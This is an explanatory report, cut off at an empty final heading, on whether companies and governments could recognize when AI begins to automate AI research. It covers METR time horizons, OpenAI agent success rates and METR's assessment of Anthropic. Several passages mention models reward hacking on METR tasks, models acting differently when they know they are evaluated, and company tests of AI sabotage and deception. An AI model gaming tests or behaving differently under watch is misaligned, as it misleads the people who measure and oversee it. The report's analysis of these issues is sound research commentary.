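# Would developers and governments recognize the start of an AI crunch period?

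## What a crunch period is and what recognizing one requires

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. If those systems came to do AI research as well as people, progress could speed up sharply. People who work on AI safety call the months or few years around that point a crunch period, or crunch time. They expect much of the danger from AI to arise during this period, along with many of the best chances to reduce it. The practical question is who would know that a crunch period had begun, and how soon.

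### Cotra's account

This report uses the definition of Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI strategy and forecasting since 2018 and is now at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In a late-2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said crunch time starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading company. Her default guess was that AI systems would become too capable for people to control about 12 months later. She also mentioned six months, 18 months and, in passing, longer periods. These estimates are her judgments, and she gave no calculation for them in the interview.

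She gave two reasons why this stretch matters. The first is that progress people had expected over the next 10, 20 or 30 years might arrive in a year or two, or even in six months, so AI could go from fairly harmless to overwhelmingly powerful before anyone had adjusted. The second is that the same systems would be unusually useful. They would, by definition, be good at AI research, and people could redirect them to protective work, such as testing whether newer systems are safe, patching security holes or preparing for engineered diseases. Crunch time is the period for doing this, because the systems cannot help enough before it and people may have lost control of them afterward. But no company gains from being the only one to redirect its systems, since a rival could catch up in the meantime.

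Cotra's hopes require that the window exist, that people notice it as they approach it, and that it last at least six months or so without any drastic slowdown. If AI instead jumped to superintelligence within days or weeks of reaching some level of generality, she said, "you wouldn't even notice probably before it's too late."

Others dispute that the risk is concentrated in one period, since the important decisions could come in several clusters, or some may already have been made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, lists many challenges besides loss of control over AI. Some would arrive before superintelligence, and some can be handled only by preparing in advance.

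Human deliberation does not speed up when research does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining the events of the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A crunch period would put company boards and ministries in a similar position, and any weeks they spent working out whether it had started would leave them less time to respond.

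### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. If a model repairs 60 of 100 faulty programs, it scores 60 percent. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off near the maximum, at which point the benchmark is no longer useful and researchers have to write a harder one.

METR's time horizon measures AI capability by the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January 2026 that the leading time horizon on software tasks would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March, a newer model had measured about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was too low. But the measurements had also become less precise. The margin of error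 on the new one ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to distinguish between strong models.

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so people can still compare models after the best ones score near the maximum on any single test. The research group Epoch AI publishes a well-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps an internal version. An index also makes it easier to distinguish fast progress from accelerating progress. If the top score rises ten points every year, progress is steady, however impressive each new model looks, but if it rises ten points one year and twenty the next, progress is accelerating.

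AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, and it comes in degrees. A model that writes code for an experiment that a person designed has taken over part of the job. One that chooses the question, runs the experiment and decides what to try next has taken over far more. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton highlight the share of changes to a company's code that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Cotra prefers this measure to executives' boasts about how much of their code AI writes. A high share would mean that people had largely stopped writing and reviewing the company's code changes themselves.

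Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. Writers disagree about how little human involvement the term requires. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a more gradual process in which AI does a big share of the coding and experiments, so the next model arrives sooner, does a bigger share, and brings the one after it sooner still. Whether the loop has begun can therefore depend on the definition. In autumn 2026, METR attributed most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, while people still directed the research. That looks like an early turn of the gradual loop, but it falls well short of the strict definition. An intelligence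 explosion is the very fast rise in AI ability that the loop would produce if it continued.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Suppose AI matches human researchers in January 2030. Takeoff is fast if vastly superhuman systems exist by that December, and slow if they don't arrive until 2045. Cotra's 12 months would be a fast takeoff, and she said she would vote to stretch them to ten years or more.

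### Five steps from evidence to action

Five things have to happen before a crunch period can change what anyone does: it must leave evidence, someone must see that evidence and interpret it correctly, others must come to agree, and someone with authority must act. An invented company, Halden, illustrates how each step can fail on its own. In March, Halden's newest internal model starts to design and run experiments, and by June it has doubled the pace of the company's research.

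Perhaps Halden keeps no record of how long a research result takes, and its models already score near 100 percent on every benchmark it uses. The staff are alert, the board would listen and the regulator has the power to step in, but none of this helps because Halden's records from June look the same as those from February.

Suppose Halden now has better records, and a log of experiments clearly shows the doubling. But two engineers keep that log for billing, and nobody who worries about safety has ever opened it.

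Or the head of research does open it, and puts the gain down to a large purchase of chips that spring. It is a sensible guess, and wrong. Her colleagues agree with her and the chief executive acts at once, by ordering more chips. Agreement and action both work perfectly well here, on top of a misreading. (The opposite error is just as available. A hiring spree could quicken the pace for a while, and a nervous reader could take it for an intelligence explosion.)

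If she reads the log correctly, she still has to persuade people. One colleague thinks the gain is confined to coding, another expects it to fade once the easy ideas run out, and the government's advisers have not seen the data. The chief executive has promised to act as soon as the senior staff agree, but in October they are still arguing.

In the last version, everyone agrees by July. Halden's safety plan calls for moving AI labor to protective work, but a rival is a month behind, and the chief executive delays the move until after the next release. Cotra thought the real companies' plans were most likely to fail this way. She said the companies had made no numerical commitments, and that one with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable AI workers might end up with 100 of them on safety.

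In Cotra's account, reading the evidence and agreeing on it are hard because the early evidence is easy to dismiss and the convincing evidence comes late. She doubted that benchmarks alone would lead anyone to sound the alarm, since a perfect score on the tests of 2025 would not have shown that a model was dangerous. She would trust observed productivity, meaning that a company finds itself making discoveries faster than before, which she called "a very late but also very clear signal." Even then, she did not think a few officials could raise the alarm on their own. She compared the situation to the early weeks of COVID, when the whole society had to have the conversation, and said it would matter a lot if a known skeptic such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looked at the data and changed his mind.

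### Who can see what

Company researchers work with new models long before customers do. According to The Indian Express, the models behind Anthropic's 2026 speed-up included three that finished training between July and October and that the company had not released by early November. Researchers can notice the difference a new model makes in their daily work, but they normally see only their own part of the company, and feeling faster is weak evidence of how fast the whole company is moving.

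Company leaders can combine the separate pieces of evidence. They have every internal model's test scores, the spending on computing power and the research plans, and they can order a change of course. They also control most of the information that everyone else gets. Cotra noted that companies readily publish benchmark scores but guard the rate at which they find better methods, because a high rate invites imitation and a low one embarrasses them in front of investors. Even people with full access can find the evidence hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations," and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

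Governments normally see released models and whatever else companies volunteer or must disclose by law. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that most of the research happens inside the companies, so policy makers struggle to get a strong sense of its pace. Cotra thought more disclosure to officials would be of limited help, because she doubted that an agency with 10 or even 50 people on the problem could interpret the evidence quickly, trust its own reading and get others to listen. She preferred publishing the data so that outside experts could debate it openly.

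The public sees products, published scores, company filings and news coverage, which can give a fundamentally different picture from the one people inside the companies have. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that Anthropic's public models alone could support an argument for one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but says the internal models rule this out. Members of the public with friends at the companies hear more. Cotra thought that these rumors had helped AI safety groups around San Francisco, but that rumors from parties could not justify costly decisions in Washington, London or Brussels. Official evidence may not settle the question for the public either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important data behind METR's finding, while OpenAI,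 on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

### Why there may be no first day

The start of a crunch period may be gradual rather than a distinct event that people either notice or miss. AI takes over research one task at a time, and a change in the trend of test scores becomes visible only after several more scores have come in.

Researchers' work can also speed up a great deal before overall AI progress does. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) attributes growth in AI capability to two inputs, more computing power for training and better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace; Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments.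 Cotra assumes that these two matter about equally, so the pace at which methods improve rises only with the square root of labor. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires labor to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or about four to nine times.

Under the same assumptions, if AI lets researchers get twice as much done, methods improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress speeds up by only about 20 to 28 percent. The researchers would notice the doubling within days, but someone comparing a handful of published scores a year could easily mistake the faster progress for noise.

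*Quickly, There's No Time* points out that people also mean different milestones when they ask how near a crunch period is. One person may mean AI that fully automates AI research, and another may mean AI that can do every task on a computer, so they can give different dates without disagreeing.

Anthropic's record in 2026 suggests several possible dates for crossing one threshold, the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. The company's scores began to climb faster around October 2025. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that the models of July 15, 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning line. Cotra wrote on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have passed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.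 The next day it made its own determination public, based on what it expected from future models, in a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

None of those dates marks the start of a crunch period as Cotra defined it in 2025, because people were still directing Anthropic's research on each date. The commentator Olle Häggström nevertheless declared that the period had arrived and called for the emergency brakes on November 11 (*Crunch time is now more than ever*, 2026). Even with access to every internal record, he and a stricter reader of Cotra's definition could disagree about the month the period began. They would be more likely to agree on a narrower question, such as when AI came to write and review most of a company's code.

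## Uneven abilities and the lack of a single test for human-level research

Cotra's definition of crunch time depends on AI doing nearly all of the research at a leading company. That research includes tasks as different as choosing questions, writing code, launching training runs, watching them for faults, interpreting the results and arguing about what to try next. AI systems are already good at some of these tasks and poor at others, a pattern that people in the field call a jagged frontier. A company could have an AI that beats every employee at half of the work and still need them for the other half, so no single score can show when AI matches a human researcher.

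### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) reports how well coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs to carry out tasks, handle the company's own research. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

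Success rates differ greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. They did worst, at 25%, on code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site ixbt.com, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* give further figures from OpenAI's report.

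| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

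If human-level research meant succeeding at 50% of tasks, AI would have reached it in analysis but not in infrastructure. That threshold is arbitrary, since a company might keep a tool that failed at half of its tasks but would not keep an engineer who did.

The overall rates also depend on which tasks people hand over. For example, an agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks would average 52% if researchers gave it equal numbers of each. If they learned what it is good at and made three-quarters of its tasks monitoring, the average would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agent. Researchers who come to trust an agent may instead give it harder work, which would hide real improvement. OpenAI cautioned that the mix of delegated tasks may have changed, so the doubling since March is only a rough guide to how much better the agents became.

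Agents also had human help on some of the tasks counted as successes. In OpenAI's previous report, from September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. TechRadar describes the November successes as tasks that agents completed without intervention. That standard is much stricter, so comparing the two reports' success rates directly could give a badly mistaken view of the trend.

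### How METR computes a time horizon

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's measurements, but METR's time horizon is a public measure based on the same tasks for every model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal that a program can check. METR pays skilled contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

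METR then runs the model six times on each task. Software and human reviewers look through the runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the fit uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten hours to 20. One way to write the curve is

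p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1. It has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task, so its 80% horizon is only a quarter of its 50% horizon.

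The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. It is also an average that hides uneven performance on tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length is therefore only part of what makes a task hard for AI. Performance varies even more between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

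### Why the readings became unclear in 2026

A curve of this kind needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. By January 2026, METR was running short of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those (METR, 2026). It estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an error range of 170 to 729 minutes. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

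Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the enlarged suite and new testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model was the same. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new estimate is within the old one's margin of error, and METR considers the new suite better, but someone looking for acceleration could easily have mistaken the revision for faster progress.

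Cheating made the problem much worse. Someone scoring a test can count a cheating run as a failure, discard it or count it as a success. The choice hardly matters when hundreds of other runs determine where the curve crosses 50%, but it matters a great deal when the crossing depends on a few long tasks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. In eight-hour days, these range from a day and a half of human work to nearly seven weeks. At one doubling every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest values equals about a year and a half of progress. An official asking whether the model could run a month-long research project could have concluded yes or no, depending on the scoring method.

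METR published a newer measurement on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks restore some of the suite's ability to measure stronger models, but most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If those estimates are consistently wrong for tasks that take people weeks, the horizon will be wrong too, and adding more tasks will not fix it.

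### From checkable tasks to research

Some of the unevenness comes from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. This works well for code and mathematics, where software can check an answer immediately. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Tests also favor tasks that software can score, because those tests are cheap to run on every new model.

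Researchers saw the limits of such tests early. In 2025, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* described results from RE-Bench, a set of stand-alone AI research problems that METR used to compare models with people. The models did better than people for the first two hours and then fell behind, so whether AI matched a human researcher depended on how long both worked. Charles Foster of METR called the benchmark "an early warning sign" because its tidy problems differ greatly from real AI research.

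METR's November suite is meant to cover part of that gap. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend, and full automation may depend on the judgment they test.

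Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They used research questions from unpublished work, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, but they suggest that an agent can complete a project and still produce results that the people who know the question best would reject. The division of labor at OpenAI looked similar in autumn 2026. The company's specialists attributed the key ideas behind its latest models mostly to people, although one researcher credited an agent with important ideas.

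In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that the public charts greatly overstate what AI can do on real work. From company data, he estimates the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he projects from benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the projected horizons did.

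Part of this gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR's contractors start a task with no background, as a new hire would, while a company's own expert may need as little as a tenth of the time. Allowing for that would still leave a factor of three or four. Some of the remainder probably comes from the messiness of real work, since METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. The 80% standard also widens the gap. In OpenAI's data, doubling the length of a task lowers success only from 46% to 35%, so tasks have to be very short before success reaches 80%. Naam's figures, which are in minutes, are a useful correction to the idea that agents can replace a researcher for a week, but they don't measure how much faster a researcher works with agents, which can save hours even if they fail half the time, as long as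 their failures are quick to spot.

### What partial automation does to the pace

A simple formula relates the share of research that AI can do to the overall pace of research. Suppose each result at Halden, the invented company described earlier, takes 100 hours of human work. If AI does a share f of that work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, each result takes 100 × (1 − f) hours, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

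| Share of work automated | Hours left per result | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 |

If the automated share grows by five percentage points each quarter, Halden's pace rises by about 5% in the first quarter, an increase that a good hire could also explain. The pace doubles after two and a half years and reaches ten times its original level after four and a half. Another five points in the next quarter takes it to 20 times. Halden would therefore have the weakest evidence of a speed-up early on, when it had the most time to prepare.

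Measurement errors also matter more as automation increases. If Halden estimates that it has automated 10% of its research, plus or minus five percentage points, the true speed-up is between 1.05x and 1.18x. If it estimates 90% with the same margin of error, the speed-up is between 6.7x and 20x.

The formula leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If people at Halden had to spend six minutes checking each hour of automated work, automating 90% of the work would make it 5.3 times as fast instead of 10, and full automation would make it only 10 times as fast. The late surge would be much smaller until AI could do the checking as well.

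The formula also treats the remaining work as fixed, although people can switch tasks. A project might take five weeks of coding by Halden's engineers, followed by five weeks of design and interpretation by its scientists. Automating the coding cuts the project from ten weeks to five. If the engineers can then take on half of the scientists' work, it falls to two and a half weeks, a fourfold speed-up rather than the twofold one the formula gives. But if the scientists were already working on one project while the engineers coded another, the scientists were already limiting the pace, and automating the coding speeds up nothing unless the engineers can help them.

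Tasks can also substitute for one another. A scientist with little time to code has to choose the most promising of ten ideas, but if coding takes almost no time, she can try all ten, and her judgment matters less. Cotra's square-root rule, which allows this kind of partial substitution between labor and computing power, can also describe coding and judgment. Under that rule, if coding is half of the work and becomes 100 times as productive, the pace of research rises tenfold. The bottleneck formula would let the pace at most double, because it assumes that research needs coding and judgment in fixed proportions. With enough substitution, the pace could rise sharply while AI still had poor judgment, and someone waiting for AI to pass a test of judgment would notice the speedup late.

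But trying all ten ideas also takes ten times the computing power. If experiments that can't be sped up take a fifth of the time from idea to result, automating all the human work makes research at most five times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report, likewise warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast as its measures of agent activity.

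OpenAI's figures from November fit that warning. The ixbt.com article reports that agents' daily working time per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. On OpenAI's own version of Epoch's capability index, its best models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, but the true difference could be smaller or larger because the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. A company would see roughly these results whether it was on the early, flat part of the bottleneck curve or computing power was going to hold back its progress for years.

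## Measuring from inside a company how much AI speeds up AI research

A company has better evidence about its own research than benchmark scores alone. It can record who does the work, how long it takes and how much computing power each improvement needs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 such measures. Few companies tracked them consistently at the time.

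### What a company could track

Ten of the measures concern how much of the research AI does or how fast AI is improving. Each could mislead in ways that are fairly easy to see from its definition.

| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI scores on research tests | Which parts of the job AI could do | Tests are tidier than real research, and answers can leak into training data |
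| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | People may have found the improvements without AI |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Where AI helps most | People misjudge their own speed |
| Surveys on AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI is shaping the research | Staff may not know how far a colleague relied on AI |
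| Tracked researcher time | Which tasks people have stopped doing | Hours spent say little about results |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff | A growing company can hire and automate at once |
| Division of computing power among activities | Whether AI is doing more internal work | Agents can use a lot of computing power and achieve little |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labor | Chip prices and salaries also change it |
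| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much independence AI has | Agents may rarely use the permissions |

The remaining four measures concern oversight. A company can tell a model to sabotage an experiment and see whether its monitoring detects it, or test models for a tendency to deceive. It can also count the defects in AI-made work and the times AI has actually tried to subvert research. These measures help show whether people can keep up with the research, but not how fast it is going. The two tests are less reliable when models recognize that they are being evaluated and behave differently, which is increasingly common.

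Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together. Suppose computing's share of research spending at Halden, the invented company, rises from 60% to 80%. Agents may be doing more of the work, or chips may cost more. If Halden's researchers also spend half as much time coding, and the computing power needed to reach a fixed score starts falling twice as fast, higher chip prices are a poor explanation.

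### METR's access to Anthropic

METR had many of these records for its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

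According to METR's summary, reproduced on the blog thezvi, METR saw data including scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, the efficiency of training methods over time, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of agreed topics but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

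*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models for this assessment, so it relied on Anthropic's scores and could not have rerun the underlying tests. METR also relied on two Anthropic researchers for data, analysis and feedback, and believed they were the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration. It kept control of its conclusions.

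Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. This range reflects the team's overall judgment and is separate from the statistical interval around the benchmark estimate.

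METR considered a large acceleration surprising in principle for two reasons. Improvements tend to get harder to find, and, as in Cotra's calculation, progress in methods has to speed up much more than overall progress does.

### How two slopes give a speed-up

The benchmark estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, chooses a date at which the trend may have changed, and fits one line before that date and another after it. The speed-up is

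r = b₂ / b₁

where b₁ is the number of points gained per year before the break and b₂ is the number gained per year after it. If scores rose by 15 points a year and then by 28.5, r is 1.9. A year at the new rate brings as much progress as 1.9 years at the old one.

METR's main estimate was 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR said in its report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

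The ratio can change greatly with the choice of break date. Anthropic made similar calculations around the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. In the second calculation, the slope after the break depended on a jump that had taken about two months.

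By October, METR had scores from several more internal models. It dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so that they fit on the same timeline as public ones. The extra scores made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. METR's estimate of the speed-up was also higher than the 1.7 given in the technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that the difference came from including the newer models.

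The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out uncertainty about the index's scale. Benchmark results show which tasks a model completed, but not how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If a new model solves ten problems that its predecessor could not, the size of the advance depends on how much harder those problems are than the ones the predecessor solved. METR estimated speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions about the spread of difficulty, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. The past 12 months of progress could therefore equal 13 to 35 months at the old rate.

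The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

The estimated speed-up depends as much on the earlier slope as on the recent one. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, as METR thought possible, the estimate would overstate the speed-up. In the example above, raising the earlier rate from 15 points a year to 18 would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6. Every version METR reported shows some acceleration, so the evidence that progress sped up seems much stronger than the evidence for exactly how much.

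### Separating AI from other causes

A steeper slope doesn't show that AI caused the change, since larger models, better hires or an unusually productive method could have the same effect. METR had the company's compute records, so it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The other causes were harder to rule out. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

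METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This was a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share. If the pace had risen to 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the increase would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.7 times. METR thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025, when the trend first changed.

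One candidate is reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains models to work through problems step by step. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index also started rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to plausibly be the cause. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up this way until late 2025, so the company may have gotten the same one-time benefit later.

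This is a serious alternative because it explains both the size of the change and why it happened at two companies at different times. It is also compatible with METR's account of late 2025. The two explanations differ on what kept the pace high through October 2026. For METR's 80% figure to be right, the earlier causes must have weakened while AI's contribution grew. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which would not be expected from a one-time improvement in training, but a few months of data are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

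If further increases followed improvements in the agents that researchers use, AI would be a more plausible explanation. A company could test the link more directly by giving some teams a new model a few weeks before others and comparing how quickly the two groups produced useful results. The comparison would miss part of the effect, because one team's discoveries also help other teams.

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and AECI relies heavily on tasks with checkable results, so the index could overstate progress in work such as choosing a research direction. But METR saw evidence that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR was less certain how far the acceleration extended to broader, vaguer work. Most of AI's contribution still came from helping human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

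METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the speed-up. It found no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months in computing power for training or experiments, data, or the search for better methods. This is weaker than a forecast that progress will continue, because METR might have missed something. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view.

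### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and identify findings that depended on redacted evidence. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

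METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but readers can't see much of the evidence it used to weigh AI against hiring or new methods. They also can't check the analysis of bottlenecks, which thezvi says Anthropic redacted. Another group could reasonably interpret the same records differently, since METR found several plausible readings of much of the hidden evidence. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

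Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive and said that publishing them could give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern is plausible, because rivals could use a detailed account of which research methods had worked. But it also means that companies may be least willing to publish the evidence that would help most in judging the speed-up.

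An earlier Anthropic report shows how much it can matter which version an outside reader sees. In August, Anthropic publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2," a level tied to one of its safety thresholds. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration," according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News (2026).

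On October 15, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives it narrower redaction rights. Six METR employees received company hardware and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. The arrangement could make future findings easier to check, but it did not apply to the November assessment.

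### Why self-reports are hard to use

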